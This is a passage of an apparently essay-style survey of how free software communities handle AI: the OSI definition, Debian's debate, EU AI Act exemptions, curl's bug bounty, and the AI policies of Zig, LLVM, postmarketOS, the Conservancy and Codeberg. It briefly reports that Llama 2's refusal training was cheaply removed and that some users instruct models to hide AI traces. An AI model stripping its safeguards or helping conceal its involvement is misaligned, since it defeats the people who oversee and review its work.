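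The security writer Bruce Schneier called the OSI's definition terrible in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*. He thought companies that wanted both secrecy and the open source label had co-opted the OSI.

The OSI's trial results don't fit that accusation very well. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral all failed, while Olmo, Pythia and three lesser-known models passed. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) saw the definition's main value in stating clearly what is not open source, though it considered the data requirements unsettled.

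Kühn's criticism holds up better. He quotes the OSI as seeing no point in a definition that no existing system could meet, but Olmo and Pythia could have met a rule requiring developers to publish their training data, because theirs was already public. A rule requiring freely licensed data is much harder to meet. Olmo would probably fail, because Ai2 can publish the web pages it collected but cannot license other people's writing. In 2025 EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, and its partners trained a small model entirely on public domain and openly licensed text. It performed about as well as Llama 2 at the same size, so the FSF's standard is achievable, but the model was years behind commercial ones.

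The definition is still at version 1.0. The Open Source Initiative held the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future in November 2026, according to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

### Debian postpones the question

Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, has to decide such matters package by package. It also has some authority here because the OSI based its original definition of open source largely on Debian's guidelines. In April 2025, the developer Mo Zhou proposed a ruling that a model released without its original training data or training program does not meet those guidelines. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records that eight other developers backed the proposal. The ruling would have kept such models out of "main", the section of the archive that Debian reserves for free software.

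Zhou compared training to compiling. A compiler turns source code into a program, and training software turns data into a model, so the data is the source. (The FSF denies in its slides that anything in a model except its software has an equivalent of source code, but it makes the same demand.) The rationale published with the proposal on Debian's site also gave practical reasons. Users need more than the weights to redesign a model, to change how it splits text into units so that it can handle another language, or to find out whether the developer trained on GPL code. Zhou somewhat overstated the difficulty of changing a model, because people make fairly deep changes to open-weight models by continuing the training on their own data. But they cannot remove anything from the original data and retrain the model from scratch.

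The proposal's appendix acknowledges that almost no model good enough to be useful would have qualified for Debian's main section. One programmer could write Emacs, but no volunteer group can easily train a large model, so the movement was setting a standard for free models that it could not yet meet itself.

Others found awkward cases already in Debian's archive. Debian has shipped gnubg, a backgammon program, since 2001. In the conference talk *Why you cannot "apt install" an LLM (yet)*, the Debian developer Pappacoda (2025) said that gnubg plays with a small neural network for which Debian has no training data, and that nobody cared for more than twenty years. In *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), Stefano Zacchiroli wrote that he found non-open data "less nasty" than non-free code. The reply was that Debian, unlike many other distributions,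 applies its standard to everything it ships, including the artwork in games.

Another group thought Zhou had asked for too little. The *Counter-Proposal* (2025) would have admitted only models whose developers had obtained every work legally and honored every license. Other models could not have entered even Debian's "non-free" section.

Zhou withdrew Proposal A on May 8, 2025. In an exchange quoted in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), he said that the community was underprepared and that a vote without well-developed alternatives would convince fewer people. Sam Hartman withdrew a competing text the same day in *Withdrawing my option* (2025) and apologized to Zhou that months of work had come to nothing.

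Debian still has no project-wide ruling on models. Pappacoda reported in November 2025 that LLMs were excluded for the time being simply because they were too large. The dataset for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took up 40 gigabytes, while Debian's largest package was one gigabyte. The stricter text was resubmitted by its author in February 2026, in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). Debian's vote on AI that August, *General Resolution* (2026), was instead about whether contributors may use LLMs in their own work.

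### Why the label has legal value in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must write technical documentation for regulators, inform the developers who build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53 exempts open source models from the first two requirements, and Article 54 exempts foreign developers of such models from appointing a representative in the EU. The copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory because an open license doesn't show what a model was trained on.

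A separate exemption covers finished AI systems. It does not apply if the system is high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, if the Act bans that kind of system, or if the Act requires its provider to tell people they are dealing with AI.

The Act's exemptions for openly licensed models do not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models have all the ordinary duties and must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Meta reports that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so an open license could not have exempted it.

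In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on who qualifies. The license must let anyone use, change and pass on the model without paying. Research-only licenses fail, as do licenses like Llama's, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Developers may sell optional services but may not require people to buy them to access the model. The Commission tolerates narrow license terms against uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, though neither the OSI nor the FSF would accept a license with such terms.

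The legal test also requires developers to release less than either organization's does. They have to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training code or the data. Microsoft released Phi-4's weights under the permissive MIT license but withheld its training data, and the model appears to pass. The long dispute over data therefore has almost no effect on who gets the European exemption.

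The exemptions came partly from lobbying. In July 2023, while EU institutions were negotiating the text, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future published a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They argued that rules for commercial products would burden volunteers and researchers who only share components. They asked lawmakers to state that posting a component in a public repository does not by itself make someone subject to the Act, and to put lighter duties on developers of smaller models. The coalition included two research groups that give their work away, EleutherAI and LAION, as well as Microsoft's GitHub, which sells Copilot and which the Conservancy had urged developers to leave a year before the paper.

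Critics expected large companies to take advantage of protections meant for volunteers. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse rated more than forty systems part by part and found that many of those advertised as open source came with little besides their weights. They warned that an exemption would give companies another reason to stretch the term, and proposed grading openness by degrees instead of applying a single label. Critics could also point to the French company Mistral, which had campaigned for light rules on open models during the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In February 2024, weeks after EU governments approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a flagship model whose weights it kept secret.

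So far the exemption seems to offer little. A company with a very large model gets nothing from it, and one with a smaller model saves some paperwork. But the compulsory summary of training content is a weak substitute for the data information the OSI requires. Under the Commission's template, a large company has to name only the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, measured by amount of content.

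### Whether open release spreads dangerous capability

Some people think that certain models should not be made public under any license, because nobody can recall them afterward. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user who asks for help with a weapon, but it cannot block people who run copies on their own machines. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but in 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid most of that training in the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

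The Open Source Initiative (OSI) leaves the issue out of its definition, and its FAQ describes responsible development, including government regulation, as a separate conversation. Its 2026 article on open weights argued that rising cybersecurity incidents make openness more important because people need to be able to inspect what they run. That is a good reply to worries about hidden defects, but it doesn't address deliberate misuse by someone who understands the model. The OSI's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backed calls for more open American models on the grounds of competition, local control and lower costs.

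In April 2026, the FSF condemned "Responsible AI" licenses, which aim to prevent misuse by forbidding uses such as surveillance and crime prediction. A Slashdot story quotes the FSF as arguing that the licenses give developers power over users, and that people are more likely to build tools without moral dangers when more software is free. Slashdot reader dgatwood objected that governments can do far more damage with the same freedom because they hold data and weapons that nobody else has.

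The FSF is probably right that restrictive licenses won't stop dangerous users, since a criminal or a secret service will ignore them. If so, a developer can stop those users only before releasing a model, and the FSF's case against restrictive licenses doesn't address when a developer should withhold one.

Zhou's proposal to Debian contained a different safety argument. Only someone with the training data can correct the underlying cause of a model's harmful behaviour, so a developer who withholds the data makes everyone else wait for a fix. Later research partly supports this. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology before training and found that the resulting models resisted long attempts to teach them the subject afterwards. This filtering works far better than training a finished model to refuse. Publishing the data would let others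 repeat the filtering, but someone with enough computing power could also restore the removed texts and retrain the model.

In July 2024 the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to keep monitoring the risk. The models it assessed were much weaker than those of 2026. EU lawmakers were more cautious. The preamble to the AI Act says that safety duties may be harder to carry out after an open release, which makes early notice of models that might pose systemic risk especially valuable. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, published in August 2026, treats where to place guardrails, and who gets a say in that decision, as open questions. California's legislators had already faced the issue in 2024, when they had to take a position on SB 1047, a bill that divided supporters of open models.

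## Project rules on AI-generated code and bug reports

Maintainers decide what their projects accept from people who use AI models, though they have no say in which models companies release. Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish programmer who leads curl, has had to decide more publicly than most. Curl transfers data over the internet, and Stenberg estimates that phones, cars, dishwashers and other products contain some thirty billion copies of it. A security flaw in curl can therefore affect almost everyone, and for years the project paid people to look for such flaws.

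### How invented flaws ended curl's bug bounty

curl started this scheme, a bug bounty, in April 2019, and the rewards ran from $500 to $10,000. About one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability. By the time Stenberg spoke at FOSDEM in February 2026, this had fallen to one in 20 or 30, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*. Many of the others came from people who had asked a language model to find a flaw and passed on whatever it wrote.

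In May 2025 Stenberg announced that he would instantly ban anyone who submitted AI slop. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that the project was "effectively being DDoSed", comparing the reports to an attack that floods a server with requests. He added that he had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help. Two months later, in *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that about 20% of submissions were slop and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. The project ended its bug bounty on January 31, 2026, which Stenberg (2026) described in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

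A model can write a plausible security report in seconds, but maintainers may need hours to find the code in question, work out whether an attacker could reach it, and try to make it fail. If each report takes three hours to check, the team spends 18 hours for every real flaw when one report in six is valid, and 60 hours when one in twenty is. Sending a report takes almost no effort, so a reward of up to $10,000 makes it worthwhile even when the chance of being right is tiny.

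Hallucinations usually harm the person who asked the AI the question, but when that person submits the answer to a project unread, the maintainers have to deal with the mistake. Bug reports are especially prone to this because a project can run automatic tests on code but not on a description of a problem. The paper *You can contribute if you* found that NumPy, SciPy, Matplotlib and several other projects accept AI-written code if the contributor discloses it, but refuse AI-written bug reports.

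Stenberg didn't put most of the blame on AI companies. He wrote in his slides that the problem was "not really about AI, but the abuse", which AI had made easy. People also sent him worthless reports they had written themselves. He did complain that AI marketing misled people, and he thought many reporters sincerely believed they had found something.

### What most projects decided

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, checked whether open source was turning against AI, as stories like curl's suggested, by collecting the rules that projects had written. They took the 2,000 active GitHub projects with the most stars, which users award much as they would bookmark a page, and searched the files that hold instructions for contributors and coding agents. They found AI policies in 245 projects, added 36 from well-known projects and organizations, including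 the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, and classified all 281 by hand. When two of the researchers independently classified the same 30 policies, they agreed on 90% of the labels.

Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Only 15 projects forbid it for every kind of contribution. Permission usually comes with conditions. Most policies (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, meaning contributors must understand, review or test what they submit, and 48.8% require them to disclose AI use. Maintainers are stricter about conversation than about code. More than a quarter of the policies (27.8%) forbid AI-written comments and discussion, twice as many as permit them.

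Projects most often enforce these rules by closing bad submissions with little or no review. Some ban the sender, and Ghostty, a terminal program, puts people who submit slop on a public list that other projects can use. The rules of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, include an instruction for unsupervised agents to stop and remove the project from their list of targets.

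Little of this is aimed at AI companies. The closest example comes from the Linux kernel's developers, who stopped requiring contributors to name the model they had used because they wanted to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies".

The 83% figure probably overstates how welcome AI is in free software as a whole. Programmers who left GitHub on principle, as the Software Freedom Conservancy had urged, took their projects out of the sample. Zig, a programming language whose developers ban AI, is hosted on the nonprofit Codeberg and is in the sample only because Hora and colleagues added well-known projects by hand. postmarketOS runs its own server. The sample also includes projects that build AI agents, and those projects are unlikely to ban AI. But projects outside GitHub are not necessarily hostile to AI. In *Interim Policy on Use of Generative AI*, a contributor to F-Droid,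 a catalog of free Android apps, proposes borrowing a text on responsible use from Debian.

The choice of list makes a large difference. *You can contribute if you*, by Gregorio Robles and Daniel German, combines an earlier, smaller version of the GitHub sample with a list that volunteers compiled for the debate about AI rules. In the GitHub sample, 69% of the policies allow AI, while in the volunteers' list, 36% prohibit it. The volunteers may well have looked harder for bans, so their list could overstate the share of projects that have one. Robles and German warn against using either source to estimate how common bans are. Both sources also provide little information about projects without a policy, and Hora and colleagues found no AI policy in about seven in eight of the 2,000 popular projects.

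### Why 42 projects prohibit AI

Robles and German focused more on the reasons for projects' AI policies than on how common each type of policy was. They had Anthropic's Claude draft a classification of 209 policies and then checked every case by hand. Forty-two projects prohibited AI, most of them for several reasons.

| Reason for the ban | Projects | Share of the 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 34 | 81% |
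| Code quality and correctness | 33 | 79% |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | 57% |
| Contributors cannot certify their right to submit the code | 15 | 36% |
| Trust and community | 15 | 36% |
| Contributors' learning | 14 | 33% |
| Ethics (labor, consent, environment) | 8 | 19% |
| Security | 3 | 7% |

Most of the bans thus rest on complaints a maintainer could have about any careless contributor. Only the eight ethical objections clearly resemble the case that unions and left-wing writers make against AI companies, though the copyright objection is also partly about companies.

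Catastrophic risk does not appear among the reasons. Its absence means little in most of these policies, which only instruct people who want to submit a patch. It means more in the eight with ethical objections, because they also cover how companies build the models and how this affects workers and the environment. Robles and German report no mention of AI escaping human control in those eight.

### Zig bets on people

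Zig's ban is among the strictest. Its *Code of Conduct* forbids text and code from LLMs, as well as the use of LLMs to correct spelling, translate, brainstorm or find bugs. People who aren't comfortable in English may write in their own language and leave readers to translate.

In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026), Loris Cro, who works for the foundation behind Zig, explains the reasons for the ban. He notes that open source maintainers could often make a change faster than they can coach a newcomer through it. Zig's developers coach newcomers anyway because most of a contributor's value comes later, once they know the code and the team trusts them. Cro compares this to poker, where you play the person rather than the cards. One such contributor, Frank Denis, went on to do work on Zig's cryptography that Cro says he wouldn't know how to price.

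Zig already received more contributions than its team could review. It then began receiving AI-written ones that didn't compile, and first submissions of ten thousand lines. Some contributors denied using an LLM, but when questioned, they were obviously relaying its mistaken answers. Cro doesn't think AI is useless, and he grants that someone who uses it could in theory be a good contributor. But he considers it irrational to bet on that person when there are plenty of other newcomers to choose from.

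Critics point out that nobody can reliably tell whether an LLM wrote a piece of code. Cro replies that this misses the point, because the team is choosing whom to spend time on. That is a reasonable answer, but the team can still spend weeks on someone who hides their LLM use well. The ban also turns away honest people who use a model with care. Robles and German argue that a good policy should not exclude people who need AI to get past a language or technical barrier, and an invitation to post in Portuguese helps only with the language barrier.

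A ban on AI work can also keep out useful changes. Bun's developers, who make a tool for running JavaScript, maintain their own version of the Zig programming language, and a change they made to it let Bun compile four times faster. Willison (2026) reported that they said they wouldn't offer the change to Zig because of its ban. He later added that one of Zig's core developers would have rejected it anyway because it had consequences for the language's design.

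### postmarketOS refuses to take part

The developers of postmarketOS, a Linux system for phones, forbid AI-generated contributions and recommending AI tools to other members in the project's spaces. In their earlier policy, they only explained why they thought AI was a bad idea. They decided to turn that explanation into a rule at a gathering after FOSDEM in February 2026, according to LWN's *postmarketOS FOSDEM 2026 and hackathon recap*.

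Besides the exploitation of workers, postmarketOS's *AI Policy* objects to AI's energy and water use, to training on people's work without consent or payment, and to employers using AI to justify layoffs. It also objects to crawlers that overload free software servers and force volunteers to install defenses like Anubis, which makes it harder and more expensive for everyone to run their own server. The developers say these are harms they "do not want to perpetuate, even if only indirectly".

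The postmarketOS developers argue that using AI would make them complicit in its harms. They don't claim that a small phone project can close data centers by turning down patches. Their argument is like the one for a consumer boycott, where someone can reasonably decline to use a product made under bad conditions without expecting to bankrupt the manufacturer.

A different weakness of the ethical argument is that it concerns how particular companies build and use AI, while the ban covers generative AI in general. A model trained by well-paid people on freely licensed text would avoid several of the objections, but contributors still couldn't use it. The developers might defend the broader ban with their practical complaints, that people who use AI often don't understand, test or accurately describe what they submit. One version of postmarketOS's *AI Policy* gives the ethical reasons first,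 while another starts with the burden on maintainers.

### LLVM holds the contributor responsible

The developers of LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, allow AI, though they share much of Cro's view of newcomers. They see review as a way to train the next maintainers, and warn that passing a reviewer's comments to an LLM "doesn't help anyone grow".

Most participants in one round table at a US meeting of LLVM developers wanted to use LLMs in their work. But LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* records that "nuisance contributions" increased in 2025. In *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, Kleckner (2026) was still settling the wording with other developers in mid-January 2026.

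Under the resulting policy, contributors may use whatever tools they like, provided they read and review everything before asking anyone else to. They must label work that contains a lot of generated material, be able to answer questions about it, and take full responsibility as its author. LLVM bans agents that act in its spaces without a person's approval. It also bans AI from tasks labelled "good first issue", which exist to teach newcomers and are rarely urgent. The project has made one exception so far, for a bot that maintains certain build files.

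Under the policy's "golden rule", a patch has to benefit LLVM by more than it costs maintainers to review. LLVM's developers call a contribution that fails this test "extractive", a term they took from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. Left-wing critics use "extraction" to mean companies taking value from workers or the commons, whereas in LLVM's policy the contributor does the extracting, and may be a student hoping to get a first patch accepted.

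LLVM's rule is fairer than Zig's to a careful programmer who uses AI, but it's harder to apply. A reviewer has to judge whether the contributor understood the work, and the contributor can use a model to help answer the reviewer's questions. The policy acknowledges that nobody can measure a contribution's value objectively and leaves the decision to the maintainers.

### When the reports turned out to be true

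When Stenberg shut down the bounty, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes in curl, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. By April 2026 the slop had practically stopped. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that almost all involved AI, and that 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, the same share as before AI.

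Abolishing the bounty may have discouraged some people who were guessing for money. But Stenberg told the Swedish news site etn.se, in *New problem*, that the main reason for the change was better tools, since countless other projects had noticed it too. People from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, confirmed this when he asked on Mastodon. The poll was informal, but the end of one project's bounty can't explain what happened at all the others.

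Stenberg remained unimpressed by the grander claims. Anthropic had offered open source projects access through the Linux Foundation to Mythos, a model with a formidable reputation for hacking. According to Stenberg's (2026) *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl received its first Mythos report on May 6. The model had analyzed 178,000 lines of code and found one real vulnerability, of low severity. Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* quotes his conclusion that the hype was "primarily marketing".

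That verdict looked weaker by the autumn. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, which she had found with the company's new OSS Scanner. If an upload failed in a certain way, curl kept using memory it had already freed. A malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and, if a long list of conditions held, make the victim's computer run the data as a program. The maintainers gave the flaw their second-highest severity rating and brought the next release forward by two weeks. They had used that rating only twice since 2021, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

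In late October one of them, Max Dymond, enrolled curl in the scanner program. The first batch, described by Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, arrived on November 5 and contained 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of them minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was completely wrong: its suggested patch would have introduced the very flaw it warned about. So the scanner had exaggerated most of its findings, but 41 of the 45 pointed to something that needed fixing. In the summer of 2025, only about one report in twenty had described a genuine vulnerability. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the older one leaves out ordinary bugs.)

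People who oppose AI on ethical grounds still tell Stenberg to ignore the slop. He answers that a vulnerability is just as dangerous when an AI finds it, and that pretending otherwise would betray curl's users. This seems right for a program like curl, especially since attackers can use the same tools. Zig's ban on using LLMs to look for bugs is easier to defend because Zig is a compiler, which rarely has to deal with a hostile server.

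### Which objections better models answer

Accurate reports turned out to be more work than invented ones. Maintainers can dismiss a false report once they have checked it, but a true one needs a fix, a review of the fix and often a public advisory. Willison (2026) relayed that in May 2026 curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that Stenberg's wife had begun to worry about his working hours. The team refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Since October 26 it has handled less serious flaws in public so that outsiders can help, even though this also lets attackers see the flaws earlier. By late November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

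People therefore still object that AI-generated reports burden maintainers, even though the reports have improved. AI has made flaws easy to find, and models now often supply a working demonstration of the problem, which makes a report easier to check. But people still have to decide which flaws matter and what to do about them.

Apple has put curl on its computers for 25 years without sponsoring the project or becoming a customer, and Stenberg says it has every right to. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers through the July break, but no company signed up out of concern about it. A critic of big companies could fault them more for this than Stenberg does.

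Complaints about quality are the most likely to fade. Robles and German sorted the 42 bans by main motive and found 18 chiefly about quality, 16 about copyright and 8 about ethics. They expect some projects to reconsider as AI output improves or the law becomes clearer. At least one already has. Hora and colleagues found that the developers of NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, had replaced their ban on AI-generated contributions with written guidance for agents. The first of Cro's complaints to fade should be the one about code that won't compile, since an agent can run the compiler before it submits anything.

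Better models won't settle the copyright question. A model may learn to avoid repeating other people's code, but that doesn't make the person who prompted it an author, and courts and legislators will decide who owns the result. The ethical objections depend mostly on how companies behave. Companies could pay data workers properly and ask before training on someone's work without needing a more capable model. Total energy use is harder to predict, because a more efficient model uses less energy per task, but people may also use it for many more tasks.

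Cro's main argument may even become stronger if models can write good patches, because Zig's developers could then run a model themselves and would gain little from a stranger's patch. They would still need people who know the code and will be around when something breaks. The argument would fail if models could fill that role too, or if people who learned to program with AI became equally good maintainers. Cro allows for this and says the Zig team will adjust its policy as it learns more.

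## Codeberg and the Software Freedom Conservancy: refuse AI or limit its damage

Stenberg and Zig's developers each decided for one project. In the summer of 2026, two nonprofits that serve many projects also took positions on AI. On June 18, the Software Freedom Conservancy published advice for people who use LLMs in FOSS work. On July 22, voting closed at Codeberg, whose members had decided to stop hosting vibe-coded programs, which are written by an AI without anyone closely reading the code. The two organizations looked like natural allies because the Conservancy had been urging developers to leave GitHub since 2022, and Codeberg was an obvious alternative.

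### How the Conservancy arrived at its advice

The Conservancy first convened a committee on AI coding tools in 2022, the year of Kühn's essay on Copilot. The Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) described the committee's ideal tool, which would respect users' freedom as far as possible. No existing system meets this ideal, and the Conservancy now calls the statement a thought experiment.

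Member projects then began asking for moral guidance on existing tools. The Software Freedom Conservancy says that half its staff and a group of volunteers formed a committee in November 2025 called "The LLM Elephant in the FOSS Room". Most of the volunteers stayed anonymous, but Stefano Zacchiroli did not. He had argued about training data at Debian and co-wrote the survey of 281 project policies.

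In April, the Conservancy got an early sign of the reaction to come. In *Eternal November*, Gingerich (2026) compared the new AI-assisted programmers to the newcomers who overwhelmed Usenet, an early discussion network, in 1993. He urged FOSS developers to welcome and teach them, and to accept that some would only use AI to change a program for themselves. Historically, he wrote, software freedom had usually meant working with others, because a private change was hard to maintain alone. Josh Triplett, posting as josh@social.joshtriplett.org, objected to the suggestion that this was only true in the past. The thread grew to 177 posts by 36 people. The Conservancy added a note saying it worried that people hadn't read to the end, and held two public video chats before the committee drafted its text.

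### Fourteen recommendations

The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* lists fourteen non-binding points in order of importance. The first two are meant to protect people who refuse to use AI. The Conservancy says other developers should support these people, "not just tolerate" them, and no employer should require anyone to use an LLM. It calls such requirements unconscionable and wants companies to adopt non-discrimination policies for staff who opt out.

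The third point caused most of the trouble. It asks FOSS projects not to "shun contributors who choose to use" these systems. A project that bans them entirely may still reject a patch made with them if it does so kindly, and a form letter is enough. Kühn later explained that the committee had argued for days about how to make this clear in a few words, but judging by the replies, it was still unclear.

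Several of the Conservancy's other points resemble rules that projects already had. Contributors should study generated code until they understand it, and submit unreviewed output only where a project has set aside a place for it. They should disclose, in machine-readable form, which system and version they used and how they used it. The Conservancy also wants them to archive their prompts and logs as if these were part of the source code, which few projects ask for.

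The Conservancy warns against concluding that LLMs are "copyright-washing-machines that ruin copyleft", since courts will need years to settle the copyright question. It is more certain that when a programmer asks a model to change a copylefted program, which is common, the changed code must stay under that program's license. It also recommends copyleft for new programs. A programmer can attach the GPL to generated code, but the license may not bind anyone if FSFE is right that nobody owns purely generated code.

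Under the eleventh point, using an LLM, even a proprietary one, is "an appropriate strategic compromise" where it can "massively accelerate" improvements to FOSS. Many readers wanted this forbidden. The remaining points call for people with the skills to build freer models, and for everyone else to use the existing ones sparingly. *Best practices for LLMs and open-source contributions* (2026), a favorable blog post, highlights the warning against letting one's skills atrophy.

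### Why Kühn would use a tool he detests

The Conservancy treats proprietary AI as a harm to reduce for as long as nobody can eliminate it. Kühn (2026) had set out the philosophy behind this approach two weeks earlier in *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Proprietary Software Usage*. He argues that people have a duty to avoid using proprietary software but a far weightier duty not to write it, because using a proprietary program harms only the user, while writing one harms everyone who ever uses it. He concludes that a developer should use proprietary software today if doing so can spare many future users from it.

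Kühn's main example is the GNU Project. Stallman could have avoided proprietary systems by building a kernel, a C library and a compiler more or less by hand, which Kühn guesses would have taken three to five people about a decade. Instead he wrote GNU Emacs for proprietary Unix systems and had it working within a year. GNU's contributors then used proprietary compilers to build their own compiler, GCC. Kühn estimates that FOSS developers worked on partly proprietary systems for at least fifteen years. He takes this sort of compromise seriously. He has calculated that 77.5% of the firmware packages in his new laptop are proprietary, but he accepts this because he works faster.

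The history is right, but the comparison with LLMs is missing a step. GCC replaced the compilers that its developers had used to build it. A developer who uses Claude to improve a text editor still needs Claude as much as before. The comparison holds only if somebody also builds a free model good enough to replace the proprietary ones, which is the Conservancy's twelfth recommendation and by far the most expensive. Kühn's premise that using proprietary software harms only the user is also weak. He makes it conditional on the user not encouraging others, and a public recommendation comes close to encouragement. In the argument that followed, he himself told a critic that people who use proprietary systems affect everyone around them, and gave Facebook as an example.

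### The reaction on the fediverse

The Software Freedom Conservancy announced the recommendations on the fediverse, the network that includes Mastodon and Lemmy. Many of the replies were furious. One reader called the text "the Chuck Schumer of generative AI recommendations", after the Democratic leader in the US Senate, whom many on the left consider too willing to compromise. Others accused the Conservancy of accommodating fascism, and one said the thread had been useful for finding people to block. Some replies praised the recommendations, and several critics began by thanking the committee for its work. The thread is a poor measure of opinion among FOSS developers, because people who are content with a document seldom write in to say so.

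Some of the anger came from a misreading. The user onepict insisted that a project that bans LLM contributions may exclude a contributor, and Kühn answered that the recommendations say so too. The user dalias went further and planned to warn people against other programs by the same developers, which the Conservancy would presumably count as shunning. In a second thread under a Software Freedom Conservancy post, someone remarked that a good programmer could get AI-assisted code past any reviewer. Other participants took this as proof of bad character. One compared it to a guest who is asked not to touch the family heirlooms and wonders aloud how the host would ever know, and wrote that such a guest should be shown out. The comparison has merit because even a rule that can't be reliably enforced helps a project judge people who boast of evading it.

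The user jens wrote that generative AI moves "the means of production from devs to model owners". Kühn replied that copyright and proprietary software had the same aim, and that copyleft had turned copyright against its owners and fought them to a stalemate. He called this using the tools of the oppressor against the oppressor. The phrase recalls Audre Lorde's line that the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house, and one reader accused him of twisting the quotation. To jens, the situation looked more like an arms race in which the other side had all the money. Jens's argument seems stronger, because anyone can attach a copyleft license to a program for free, whereas the owner of a proprietary LLM sets its price and terms and can change both.

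Lars Wirzenius, a Finnish free software developer, answered all fourteen points the next day on blog.liw.fi. He found the text better than his peers had led him to expect and agreed with the first point, but most of the rest disappointed him. The second point would let everyone decide for themselves. Wirzenius accepts private choices that affect nobody else, but he thinks LLMs are a systemic problem, much like smoking, because companies spend so much to push them everywhere. He thinks advice that works only if everyone follows it is likely to end in capitulation. He also asks why contributors would disclose their use of AI when disclosure makes rejection more likely. His last objection is that the Conservancy considers only software freedom, which he says "cannot survive if people don't."

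The Conservancy has an answer to this last complaint, though it won't satisfy Wirzenius. It acknowledges hundreds of related social justice issues, including the environment, and defers to people who specialize in them. That is reasonable for a group of software license experts, but it makes the eleventh recommendation look incomplete, because one can't call a compromise appropriate after considering only some of its harms.

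### Codeberg votes

Codeberg is a German association whose members discuss proposals at a yearly assembly and then vote online. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reported on July 23 that 358 members voted for the ban, 144 voted against it and 14 abstained. About 71% of those who took a side supported it. Around half of the active members voted, which Codeberg considers high turnout, so roughly a third of the active membership voted for the ban.

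A less controversial motion passed alongside it. Codeberg promised never to train generative AI on its users' code or data, though OMG! Ubuntu (2026) noted that it was never likely to do so. In the motion, Codeberg also calls such technologies "incompatible with responsibly creating and maintaining free & open source software". That statement is much broader than the ban, which applies only to projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects* (Posch, 2026) reports that Codeberg acted against cryptocurrency projects at the same time.

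One of the two main reasons Codeberg gave for the ban was cost. Crawlers add load to its servers, and AI demand has driven up hardware prices. A type of drive that Codeberg once bought for €700 now costs €3,700. Some projects with a single developer and virtually no users also consume as much storage and automated testing as the largest communities on the site. This is a fair complaint from an organization that relies on donations, but it supports quotas rather than a ban, because a storage limit would restrict wasteful projects whether or not they were AI-generated and still allow small generated ones.

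The other reason concerns collaboration. Codeberg's *Protecting Our FLOSS Commons from LLMs* argues that collaboration often starts around very small shared tools, and that a programmer who can generate a one-off tool has less reason to adopt and improve someone else's. In its account, maintainers then get fewer useful contributions and more slop, and they grow suspicious. People who did their own work are accused of using an LLM, while others instruct their models to hide the traces. Collaborating becomes less rewarding, so still more people generate their own software. Codeberg also accuses LLMs of "license laundering", the conclusion that the Conservancy had advised against jumping to.

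Codeberg describes this cycle from its own observation and offers no measurements, but Gingerich had noticed much the same change in April. He thought FOSS developers should accept that some people will just want to do things on their own, while Codeberg's members declined to pay for storing the results. These positions are compatible, since a program that only one person will ever use doesn't need a public host. Linuxiac's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* gives another reason for the ban, the unsettled copyright status of generated code, which matters to a site that exists to host freely licensed software.

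The enforcement is mild. Codeberg told users not to expect mass deletions or automatic scans, and said its moderators would work out the details case by case. Projects with an active community or a long history before LLMs are unlikely to be affected, even if their maintainers knowingly accept some generated contributions. Codeberg will probably tolerate small experiments. Programs created by autonomous agents, or written and maintained with heavy use of LLMs, may have to move to another host, though not right away. A typical project that follows the Conservancy's advice could therefore stay on Codeberg.

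### Objections, a departure and a stricter ban

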